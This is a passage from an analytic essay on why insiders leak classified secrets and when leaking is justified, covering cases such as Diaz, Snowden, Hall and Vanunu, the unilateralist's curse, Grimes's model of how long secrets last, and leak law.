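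Whether an insider leaks depends on what other options he believes he has. At his sentencing, Diaz admitted that he could have expressed his disapproval in other ways. Lawyers were already suing for the detainees' names, and the government released them in April 2006 in response to another lawsuit. If Diaz had expected that release, he might have left the matter to the courts, although detainees without lawyers would have waited more than a year longer.

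These conditions greatly reduce the number of likely leakers. Suppose that in the invented organisation only 200 of the 1,014 believers had access, had a trigger, were willing to accept the consequences and saw no better option, and that all 16 believers who leaked were among them. The leak rate in that group would be 8 percent, about five times the rate for all believers, but 184 of the 200 would still keep the secret.

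### How far the belief explains recent prosecutions

Of the seven leakers in the PERSEREC database, Diaz most clearly acted because he thought a secret was wrongly kept. Manning is a partial example, because her complaint about detainees explains only part of what she released. The other five had different reasons, or reasons that are harder to establish.

In 2009, Shamai Leibowitz, who translated Hebrew for the FBI, gave a blogger about 200 pages of transcripts from wiretaps of the Israeli Embassy. He feared that Israel would attack Iran and was worried about its efforts to influence Congress. He later told the judge that "idealism and misguided patriotism" had got ahead of him. He leaked out of conscience, but he was trying to prevent a war and does not seem to have objected to the secrecy of the wiretaps.

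Lawrence Franklin, an Iran specialist at the Pentagon, passed classified information orally to two pro-Israel lobbyists because he thought American policy took the threat from Iran too lightly. He wanted a few influential people to have the information and apparently did not intend it to be published. That suggests he objected little to secrecy as long as it served a policy he thought right.

Wilder's emphasis on attention fits Stephen Kim and Donald Sachtleben better. Kim, a State Department contractor, told a Fox News reporter about a secret analysis of North Korea that only 95 analysts were cleared to see. He told the FBI that the reporter had "exploited my vanity". When he pleaded guilty, he signed a statement that he was not a whistleblower, though a defendant seeking a plea deal may sign things he would not otherwise say. Sachtleben, an FBI bomb technician, gave a reporter he knew information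 about a bomb from a foiled plot in Yemen. Herbig thinks he enjoyed being the expert whom journalists consulted, and she does not report that he objected to the secrecy.

The case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, shows how a leaker's explanation can develop after the leak. In a 2007 television interview he confirmed that the CIA had used waterboarding, said it had produced valuable intelligence, and also called it torture. Prosecutors later charged him over other disclosures, and he pleaded guilty to revealing a covert officer's name to a reporter. From prison he said he had blown the whistle on torture. His doubts in 2007 may have been real, but he gave the officer's name in reply to a reporter's question, and Herbig describes him as talkative and says he enjoyed being in demand.

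On this reading, only about two of the seven leakers objected to the secrecy itself. If that share were typical, the 80 percent in the invented example would be much too high. If 6 of the 20 leakers held the belief, and 10 percent of everyone else still did, believers would leak about four times as often as the others instead of 35 times. Seven cases that prosecutors selected are far too few to establish the real figure, but they suggest that famous principled leakers make principle seem a more common cause of leaking than it is.

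More recent cases are just as mixed. In 2023, FBI agents arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for sharing classified documents with friends in an online chat group. His lawyers said he wanted to educate his friends about world events. Sharing the documents in a private group fits a wish to inform or impress friends better than a belief that the public was entitled to them.

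Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to disclosing top-secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. Some accounts attribute the leak to conscience. The charges did not require the court to decide why he acted, so his conviction neither confirms nor refutes that explanation.

Nathan Laatsch worked on computer systems at the Defense Intelligence Agency, in a division that guards against insider threats. In May 2025 prosecutors charged him with trying to pass classified information to a friendly foreign government. According to the Justice Department, he wrote that he did not share the values of the Trump administration, and he later expressed interest in becoming a citizen of the other country. If the account is accurate, he had rejected the people in charge of the secrets, which may be enough to make someone stop feeling obliged to keep them. But he is accused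 of offering the information privately to another government, and he does not appear to have argued that the public should see it.

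## Is exposing wrongdoing different from handing over the protected technology?

Yes, and the difference matters most in deciding whether a leak was justified. Exposing wrongdoing informs people who can correct it, while handing over a usable design gives the recipient a new power that nobody can take back. The main tests that philosophers and lawyers have proposed for leaks favour Ellsberg, give mixed results for Snowden and provide almost no support for Hall. Hall's defenders make the serious objection that telling the public about a monopoly does not end it.

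### Four tests for a justified leak

Delmas starts with what is wrong with leaking in a democracy. Citizens decide, through elections and laws, who may use the state's powers, including the power to keep secrets. An official who discloses classified information overrides that decision. Delmas calls this "political vigilantism" when the leaker does it to challenge the state's use of power.

Delmas thinks it can still be justified, under three conditions. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should generally have tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. The leaker must also take serious precautions against harm, including editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully. She treats these as constraints that normally apply, and does not claim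 that they settle every case.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts leaking more reluctantly. In his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*, he argues that courts and Congress seldom discover abuses in secret programmes on their own because they depend on the executive branch for information. Leaks fill the gap, but he calls this "bitter medicine". Aftergood (2014), in a review also titled *Secrets and Leaks*, quotes Sagar's five conditions. The disclosure must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on "clear and convincing evidence", pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, be as limited as possible, and be made publicly by the leaker.

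The last condition reflects Sagar's doubts about anonymity. Manosevitz points out in *Secrets and Leaks*, another review of the book, that nobody elected the leaker or the journalist. Sagar wants the public to look closely at their motives, which is difficult if the source is anonymous. He makes an exception for gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because even well-meaning officials might keep quiet if they had to identify themselves. Delmas is more permissive and thinks the likely retaliation is enough to justify anonymity.

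The political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks that a leaker takes a moral risk, and that only fellow citizens can judge afterwards whether he was right to take it. In *Just and Unjust Leaks*, Walzer argues that conscience may justify refusing to serve in the army but not making a decision that affects large numbers of other people. Officials also decide under uncertainty, but analysts advise them and colleagues watch them, while a whistleblower usually decides alone.

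Walzer would regard a disclosure as civil disobedience if the whistleblower first tried to persuade her superiors, acted openly, and gave the documents only to people she had good reason to trust. He thinks she should probably still be punished, but the worse the conduct she exposed, the milder the punishment should be. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Secret Sharers* (2018), two political scientists criticised this position from opposite sides. One of them, Peter Feaver, thought Walzer was too ready to defend whistleblowing.

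The law professor Yochai Benkler wants Congress to turn a test of this kind into a criminal defence. Benkler (2014), in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, argues that security agencies make mistakes like any other large organisation, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting them. Under his proposal, a defendant would have to show three things:

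- he reasonably saw the disclosed conduct as illegal, or as a substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance
- he used reasonable means to limit the harm
- he chose a channel reasonably likely to bring the information to the public.

The government could then defeat the defence only with clear and convincing evidence that a specific, imminent and substantial harm outweighed the expected benefit.

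Benkler puts more weight on what the leak revealed than on why the leaker acted. An official with a grudge who exposed torture could use the defence. A principled leak is defined by its motive, so it would fail his test if it exposed nothing wrong.

### Ellsberg and Snowden under the tests

Benkler calls Ellsberg's disclosure of the Pentagon Papers "the paradigm case of defensible whistleblowing", and Walzer thinks most Americans have probably come to believe Ellsberg did the right thing. The papers concerned decisions about war, and Ellsberg approached senators first and held back the volumes on diplomacy. He did not meet the demand for openness at first, since he hid while the newspapers were publishing, but he then surrendered and stood trial.

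Snowden is harder to judge, and people applying the same test disagree about him. Aftergood thinks he met most, if not all, of Sagar's conditions. The documents were official, and he named himself. But officials disputed whether the threat to public safety was disproportionate, and the leak went well beyond the bulk collection of telephone records. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, thinks Snowden failed even the first condition, that a leak must reveal an abuse. Later appeals court rulings against the telephone programme make that view harder to defend, at least for that part of the leak.

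Sagar (2015), in *Against Moral Absolutism*, concludes that Snowden and Greenwald treated privacy and transparency as values that override all others, and so disrespected the procedures of a constitutional democracy. A reply, *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015), accuses him of caricature and of barely mentioning Snowden's own words. The criticism has some force, because Sagar relies heavily on Greenwald's writing, and Snowden let journalists decide what to publish, which a believer in total transparency would have had no reason to do.

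The tests also differ on whether Snowden had to complain first. Walzer requires it, but Delmas excuses him because officials had retaliated against earlier NSA whistleblowers who used lawful channels. PEN America's *Secret Sources* (2015) adds that in January 2013, shortly before Snowden's disclosures, Congress passed a law removing most of the whistleblower rights that national security contractors had. That makes his failure to complain easier to excuse.

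Snowden fled abroad, and Aftergood considers his refusal to defend himself in court arguably a worse breach of faith than breaking his secrecy agreement. Delmas replies to this kind of objection that accepting punishment is only one way to show sincerity, and that exile is also a sacrifice.

Snowden's disclosures are better judged separately than as a whole. His case is strong for the telephone programme. Benkler would treat a later change in the law as conclusive proof that disclosing the practice was reasonable, and Congress did change the law in 2015. For the rest of the collection, much of which Snowden had probably not read, his defence depends mainly on his choice of recipients. Benkler accepts that choice as the main way to limit harm in a bulk leak, provided the recipient can handle sensitive documents responsibly. Walzer approves of the Guardian and the Washington Post as recipients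 but faults Snowden for also sharing information with the South China Morning Post, which Snowden had no reason to think was committed to American democracy.

### What evidence does and what a design does

A leaker who releases evidence submits his judgement to others, who can reject it. The Guardian's report on the telephone programme did not enable its readers to collect anyone's call records. Snowden's supporters still had to persuade judges and legislators that the programme was wrong, and if he had been mistaken, those officials could have left it in place.

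A government that receives a working design can build the device whatever the public thinks. If the leaker has misjudged that government, nobody else has a chance to correct him.

Redaction also affects the two kinds of material differently. An editor can black out an agent's name and still prove that an agency broke the law. A design's measurements and materials make it both dangerous and useful. If Hall had removed them from his reports, the Soviets would have learned little that helped them build a bomb.

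People can reverse the decisions that published evidence leads to, even though nobody can recall the evidence itself. Congress ended the telephone programme and could bring it back. But no vote in Washington could have taken the bomb away from the Soviet Union after 1949, and no company can recall the weights of an AI model once someone else has copied them.

The distinction is not always clear, because evidence can also help an adversary. Benkler describes how Morton Seligman leaked decoded messages about the Japanese fleet to a reporter in 1942. The messages contained no instructions for making anything, but publishing them could have shown Japan that the United States was reading its naval codes, and Japan could then have changed the codes. Seligman had no wrongdoing to expose, so Benkler would deny him the defence. Documents about surveillance carry a similar risk, since they may show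 a target how to avoid it.

A practical way to sort such material is to ask whether it would still serve the leaker's purpose if recipients could only read and argue about it. The Pentagon Papers would have, but Hall wanted the Soviet Union to be able to resist American pressure, so his description of implosion served his purpose only if the Soviets could use it to build a bomb.

### Can exclusive control itself be the wrong?

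Hall's defenders can reply that these tests assume the wrong remedy. If the danger was that only one country had the bomb, a newspaper article about it would not have removed that danger. Only a second country with the bomb, or an agreement to share control of it, would have done so. On this view, Hall had to hand over the technology itself because nothing less would have worked.

The reply also challenges the idea that fellow citizens should be the judges. The people most at risk from an American monopoly lived outside the United States and had no vote there. Hall had some reason to worry about them. According to Gusterson, Hall was concerned by reports at Los Alamos that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told physicists the "real" target was the Soviet Union. In the 1990s Gusterson asked a Russian weapons designer how he had felt about giving Stalin the bomb. The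 designer said he could finally sleep again after four years.

Hall's defenders could also borrow an argument from Walzer. He writes that anyone who can stop an ongoing massacre should do so, regardless of the harm to the killers. If that is right, citizenship and secrecy rules should not have stopped someone who could prevent a nuclear attack. But Walzer is describing a crime in progress, and Hall was trying to prevent one that he thought might follow a future depression.

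Handing over a weapon design can be right. Suppose a German physicist in 1944 had found that Hitler was close to getting a bomb and had sent the plans to London. Few people would condemn him. Delmas holds that there is no duty to respect a tyrannical state's allocation of power, and she does not think that helping a foreign power is always unjustifiable. She cites the legal scholar Youngjae Lee, who treats treason and espionage as another kind of vigilantism and argues that they, too, can sometimes be justified.

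The reply therefore shows that a leak need not always go to the public. A leaker must still choose the recipient carefully, limit the harm and have good grounds for what he believes, and Hall did badly on all three. These requirements should be stricter for a weapon design than for a document, because nobody can correct the mistake later.

He chose to give the material to Stalin's government, and did so in secret. This helped a dictatorship become the second country with the bomb, rather than putting the bomb under shared control. Secrecy also made the transfer less useful as a restraint, because American leaders could not be deterred by progress they did not know about. Some historians argue that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, although other causes make that hard to establish.

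Hall also consulted almost nobody. The only person known to have advised him, Sax, already agreed with him. Delmas might excuse Hall from complaining to the laboratory's managers, since that might well have been useless. But he could still have sought advice from a colleague like Bohr, who was visiting Los Alamos and shared his worry about a monopoly. Hall could have asked whether helping the Soviets was wise without admitting that he was considering it himself, though even that would have carried some risk.

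Hall could not have known most of what his decision depended on. In October 1944 nobody had tested an atomic bomb, the war with Germany was not over, and the United States had not settled its postwar nuclear policy. The depression he feared did not come. In old age he admitted that he had misunderstood the Soviet state, but he could have known more about it at 19, because American newspapers had reported Stalin's show trials and his 1939 pact with Hitler.

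A defender could fairly say that waiting was also a gamble, and that no nuclear war followed. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years of nuclear monopoly, and nobody can tell whether a longer monopoly would have ended worse. Other people were trying to end the monopoly by different means. Gusterson notes that Oppenheimer hoped to put nuclear weapons under international control, while Hall relied on each side deterring the other. In 1946 the United States proposed international control at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. That failure helps Hall's case a little, but he could not have foreseen it, and a Soviet government with its own bomb on the way had less reason to compromise.

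Hall's fear of a monopoly was reasonable, but his act was not justified given what he knew. In the Los Angeles Times statement, he claimed that he had first intended only to tell the Soviets that the project existed. That would still have been espionage, but much easier to defend than giving them the design.

### Vanunu and the *Progressive* article

Mordechai Vanunu revealed technical details of Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme when he exposed it. He was a technician at the nuclear plant near Dimona until 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs inside it, which he gave to the Sunday Times in London in 1986. Israel had never admitted to having nuclear weapons. Experts who examined his material for the newspaper estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 of them, far more than most outsiders had thought.

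Before the article appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage after a closed trial, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

Vanunu's disclosure resembles Ellsberg's more than Hall's. He went to a newspaper, under his own name, and told Israeli voters about a major policy their government had hidden from them. The case against him is that ambiguity about its nuclear weapons may have served Israel well, by deterring its enemies without pushing them to build their own. Since the leak, Israel has continued to neither confirm nor deny that it has them.

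Vanunu needed proof because Israel would have denied a bare claim, but the proof also showed how the plant worked. Newspapers can reduce this problem by having experts check the details and printing only their conclusions. The Sunday Times had experts check the material, but it also published photographs and a description of the production process. The photographs probably helped readers believe the story more than they helped any government build a bomb, but the description is harder to defend on that ground.

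In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written it from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He was an outsider with no security clearance, and he wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb did little except discourage the public from debating it. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone produced it.

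Judge Robert Warren granted an order against *The Progressive*. He reasoned that the article, unlike the historical Pentagon Papers, contained technical information. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The magazine then published the article, and no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

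Warren's point about medium-sized countries shows that the same information can be much more useful to some recipients than to others. Most readers of *The Progressive* could not use a general explanation of the bomb, because they had no uranium, plutonium or laboratories. A government with a weapons programme might save months of work. Hall's single sheet on implosion would also have been useless to most people, but he sent it to one of the few governments able to use it.

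Morland had a better argument than Hall for revealing technical information, because he had found it without breaking a promise. If a journalist could piece it together, a foreign government probably could too, and the secrecy protected less than officials claimed. But gathering scattered facts into one clear account can save a weapons programme time.

### What the law allows

Under US law, guilt does not depend on whether a leak did the public any good. The Supreme Court held in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) that a conviction under the Espionage Act requires bad faith or knowledge of wrongdoing, according to a reference article from Salem Press. In practice, this requirement protects leakers very little. *Implications of our post subpoena world* (2018), a commentary on the prosecution of the FBI agent Terry Albury, states that the Justice Department needs to prove only the Act's "reason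 to believe", not that any harm occurred.

Who receives the information can affect the sentence. A separate section of the Act punishes people who deliver defence information to a foreign government, with penalties up to life imprisonment and, in some cases, death. But a leaker who exposes a crime through the press has no more right to a public interest defence than one who exposes nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What we owe whistleblowers* criticises this in discussing Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst sentenced to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter classified information about drones.

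*The Public Interest Defense*, a Northwestern University law journal article, describes law professor Heidi Kitrosser's proposal to change the law so that courts would weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harms, without simply deferring to the government's account of those harms. The article considers genuine reform unlikely to succeed, and notes that in Congress even the more modest proposals to protect the press made little progress.

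Canada has a narrow public-interest defence for people permanently bound to secrecy, such as intelligence officers. The defendant must have acted to reveal an offence that he reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while working for the government. The public interest in disclosure must also outweigh the interest in secrecy. Unless he was trying to prevent death or serious injury, he must first have taken his concern to a senior official and then to a review body, without getting a response in a reasonable time.

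Ellsberg might have failed this test, because misleading the public about a war is not necessarily an offence. Snowden would probably have failed it because nobody has found evidence that he made a formal complaint. Someone who objects only to a monopoly has no offence to report. The defence also does not cover the separate crime of giving protected secrets to a foreign state.

The Tshwane Principles of 2013, which non-governmental organisations drew up as a model for national laws, are more generous but not binding. They recommend that courts consider a public-interest defence whenever an official faces prosecution for a disclosure that other whistleblower rules do not protect. Benkler based his list of especially important disclosures on them, and it includes human rights violations, secret laws and surveillance.

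The principles also come close to separating evidence from capability. Under them, a state should not hide the fact that it has nuclear weapons, but it may keep secret the details of how it makes them. Vanunu could use that distinction to defend revealing Israel's arsenal, though not everything he disclosed about the plant. It would not help Hall, because he gave away details of manufacture.

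## How much does it matter that one dissenter is enough?

The risk from a single dissenter is greatest when many people know the secret. Even if almost everyone with access correctly thinks that disclosing it would do harm, one person who disagrees can disclose it anyway. The chance that someone will do so grows quickly with the size of the group, though it also depends on whether people form their opinions independently and how often they act on them.

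### The most optimistic estimate decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing could help others develop defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group thinks publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

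This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone wants what is best for the public and nobody is unusually biased. Some people overestimate the value of a disclosure and others underestimate it. If anyone can act alone, the person with the highest estimate decides for the whole group. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

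In the model, each of N people forms an estimate equal to the disclosure's true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is negative, so the disclosure would do harm, and let p be the chance that any one person misjudges it as good. The chance that all N people judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent for 5 people and 63 percent for 100. The paper's example uses less reliable judges. The action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so each person has about a 16 percent chance of misjudging. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about one half.

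Adding people usually makes a group's average estimate more accurate, provided they judge independently and without a common bias. But it also pushes the highest estimate further above the true value. A larger group can therefore be more likely to do the wrong thing even though its average estimate is more accurate, because one member is enough to act.

One of the authors' historical examples is Joseph Rotblat, who later resigned from the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell no one. He assumed that other physicists could make the same discovery. When war broke out, he decided that the risk of a German bomb outweighed the danger of speaking. He told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. The authors don't claim to know whether he was right. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner,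 was wrong to release a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Holding the belief and acting on it

In this model, everyone who thinks a disclosure is good makes it. Most real insiders with that opinion keep the secret, for reasons such as fear of prison or lack of opportunity. To allow for this, let q be the chance that a person who thinks the disclosure is good actually makes it. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − (1 − pq)^N.

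| People with access (N) | Chance of misjudging (p) | Chance of then acting (q) | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 10% |

If 1,000 people have access, a leak is more likely than not, even though 99 percent of those who favour it do nothing. On average, 100 people wrongly favour it and one of them acts. If the organisation had given only 100 people access, the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent.

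Reluctance to act also prevents some disclosures that should happen. Suppose ten people know about serious wrongdoing, each has a 60 percent chance of correctly thinking the public should hear of it, and 1 percent of those who think so would act. The chance that anyone speaks is about 6 percent. If 1,000 people knew, it would be more than 99 percent. When punishment deters most insiders, serious wrongdoing known to only a few people can stay hidden, and some legitimate secrets known to many will still leak.

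### Colleagues who think alike

These formulas assume that people judge independently. Colleagues often don't, because the same employer hired and trained them, they hear the same briefings, and they talk to one another.

When insiders share an opinion, a leak is less likely, but several leaks at once are more likely. Suppose again that each of 1,000 people has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a harmful disclosure, but that they all agree. One time in ten everybody misjudges it, and otherwise nobody does. If 1 percent of those who favour the disclosure act, the chance of a leak falls from 63 percent with independent judgments to 10 percent. But when the shared opinion is wrong, about ten people leak instead of about one.

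Real organisations fall somewhere between these extremes. Discussion can also change how many people favour disclosure, since a colleague's arguments may persuade someone either way. One person's decision can influence another's too, as when Saville Sax encouraged Theodore Hall.

A dissenter should therefore consider how his colleagues reached their opinions as well as how many disagree with him. A comment on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement is little better evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

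### Deliberating, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": when any member of a group could act alone for the common good, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias towards acting. The principle does not forbid acting alone, and they suggest several ways to follow it.

The simplest approach is for the group to share evidence and arguments. This is difficult for a potential leaker, who may not know who else has access to the secret and could lose his own access by asking colleagues what they think of a leak. Explaining the evidence may also require disclosing the information in dispute. People can remain divided even when they all know the same facts.

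Someone who can't consult anyone can still correct his estimate. He should ask what the disclosure would be worth if he were the most optimistic person in the group, because his decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if his estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. For a disclosure with a true value of −1, the higher threshold would reduce the chance of a leak from about 50 percent to 9 percent.

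The threat of punishment has a similar effect, since a person who expects to go to prison will usually leak only if he thinks the benefit is large. But legislators do not set penalties according to how many people know a secret, so the same penalty could deter too much in a small group and too little in a large one.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest leaving the decision to someone else while keeping one's own opinion, which they call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because tall people are no more likely than others to be too optimistic. A majority vote would do better. If five people each have a 16 percent chance of misjudging, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one wrongly favours disclosure, but only about a 3 percent chance that a majority does. If a real vote is impossible, each person can choose to act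 only if they think most of the others would approve.

Scientists have sometimes managed to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

Another option is to defer to existing laws and institutions, such as classification rules, which leave decisions about disclosure to designated officials. But Bostrom and colleagues admit that an institution can be biased. Officials deciding whether to publish evidence of their own misconduct are one example. National rules also don't solve the problem between countries, since the government most optimistic about releasing something can still release it.

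### Ellsberg and other mavericks

The Pentagon Papers are an awkward case for the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people cleared to read the study would have opposed leaking it, so Daniel Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the majority. They acknowledge that this seems a bad outcome, and that mavericks who defied their contemporaries often brought about what people now regard as progress. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), they also admit that the principle could be read as implying that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

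They reply, in part, that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that people may once have deferred too much to authority, so that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of independence. Where people still defer too much, removing the curse alone could make things worse. The 2013 version adds that mavericks may have been lucky. If many of them were in effect betting on the benefits of science, their successes are closer to one winning bet than to hundreds of separate ones.

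*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* rejects the principle as a general rule. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. The post argues that tribal loyalty, imprisonment and lost promotions still discourage dissent, and that a general rule of conformity would discourage it further. This argument is fairly strong for government secrets, because an insider who leaks them risks his career and his freedom. But the post's examples are people admired for being right, so they don't show how often people who act alone are right.

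The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it accepts that caution is needed. It claims that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". Hall is a counterexample if his account of his motives is even roughly true, because he understood that the bomb was dangerous and gave that as his reason for sharing information about it.

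The principle can also help a group that is doing wrong. The 2013 version describes a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss acts on his own judgement instead of deferring to the others. An insider in a department that is hiding its own crimes has a similar reason not to defer to his colleagues. A commenter on the forum post applies this to the Pentagon Papers, arguing that most of the people who chose not to leak them had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed.

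### Who belongs in the imagined vote?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Ellsberg might have won if the imagined vote had extended to people without access to the study. They leave open whether such a vote should include everyone who could act, everyone competent to judge, or everyone affected.

The choice matters especially for secrets, because the body that keeps a secret also selects the people who know it. Employers and security investigators look for people who will keep secrets, and those who come to object may resign, as Rotblat did. A vote among the remaining insiders is therefore likely to favour secrecy whatever the document contains. Bostrom and colleagues worry about the opposite bias in other cases. People who dislike a project may never acquire the means to carry it out, so those who can are unusually keen on it.

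Including everyone affected would reduce the employer's influence on the result, but outsiders cannot judge a document they have never seen. The leaker has to guess what they would think, and he can easily assume they would agree with him. Hall could have imagined most of the world voting against an American monopoly on the bomb, but the same voters might have refused to give the design to Stalin.

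A better test is whether outsiders with different political views would still support the leak after hearing the strongest case for secrecy. Ellsberg's leak might well have passed, because the study described misleading statements by presidents of both parties, and supporters of either party had reason to want the truth.

An insider also can't learn much about his colleagues' opinions from the fact that none of them has leaked. Suppose 100 people know a secret, and each one who favours disclosure has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks would be 55 percent if 60 of them favoured disclosure, and 90 percent if only 10 did.

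### Vetoes and later checks

The opposite error occurs when an official release needs everyone's approval. Suppose five offices must all agree to publish a document that the public ought to see, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is 41 percent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

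An agency with this kind of rule will keep too many secrets even if all its officials are conscientious. Leaks can correct some of the excess, but not reliably, because the documents that leak may not be the ones officials were wrong to withhold.

The harm one mistaken leaker does also depends on whether anyone can correct the mistake later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already control much of the problem. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, because that testing exists to find such dangers.

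Journalists can provide a similar check on a leak. After Ellsberg's study reached the New York Times, its editors could still decide what to print, and judges could consider whether publication would do harm. This check is weaker if several news organisations have the same material because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the material will be published if just one of them thinks the public interest outweighs the risk.

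Armstrong thinks the curse deserves the most attention where later checks are missing or untested. His examples are rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three. Giving away a usable weapon design, as Hall did, is dangerous for the same reason.

### Grimes's estimate of how long secrets last

To forecast leaks, we need to know how often people expose secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate this rate from three secrets that came out, to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed hidden.

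In his model, N people know a secret and r is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. (Grimes calls this chance p, but it combines belief and action.) If N stays the same, the chance that the secret comes out within t years is:

1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − r)^N))

Grimes assumed that each of the three secrets had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He then calculated the lowest yearly rate that fitted this assumption.

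| Secret and person who exposed it | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest rate per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance (Edward Snowden) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment (Peter Buxtun) | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound FBI forensic tests (Frederic Whitehurst) | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the tests before the scandal became public in 1998.

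Grimes used the lowest rate, which favours the secret-keepers. At that rate, the chance of exposure over ten years stays below 5 percent only if no more than 1,257 people know the secret. At the FBI rate, the limit would be 21 people. For a secret known to 1,000 people, the chance of exposure within ten years ranges from about 4 percent at the lowest rate to 89 percent at the highest, which is too wide a range for an employer to plan around.

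The paper also contained a mathematical error. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for constant risk where the risk changed as people died. In some of his graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out went down over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk year by year, and said his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, agreed that the error made little difference to the conclusions, but thought the corrected model was still just a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions.

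Even after the correction, the constant-group formula has another problem, because its results depend on whether time is measured in years or weeks. When time is measured in years, the chance of exposure cannot reach 95 percent in less than about three years, however many people know the secret. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks, and his largest imagined conspiracy reached 95 percent in 14 weeks. The choice of unit matters much less for small groups.

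The data are a more serious weakness. The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's total staff, but Robbins thinks only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about the programme. If 300 people knew, the estimated rate would be 100 times higher. The Tuskegee figure comes from recent staffing of the whole Public Health Service, not from the much smaller division that ran the experiment.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals and hid the truth mainly from the men they studied. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators, so their disclosures are weak evidence of how often conspirators talk. Dentith's objection matters less for estimating leaks by insiders, since all three men worked in or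 for the institutions they exposed.

Grimes also had no data on secrets that never came out, and he accepts that this could make his rates too high. He thinks his generous headcounts, which make the rates too low, more than make up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets people have kept.

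## Have digital copying and anonymous submission systems made leaking easier?

Digital copying and anonymous submission systems have made it much easier to copy secrets and find a publisher than it was in Ellsberg's time, but they have not clearly made leaking safer. Digital records of who opened a file have probably increased the risk of being identified, and the risk of punishment depends mostly on prosecutors and judges.

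### The labour of copying

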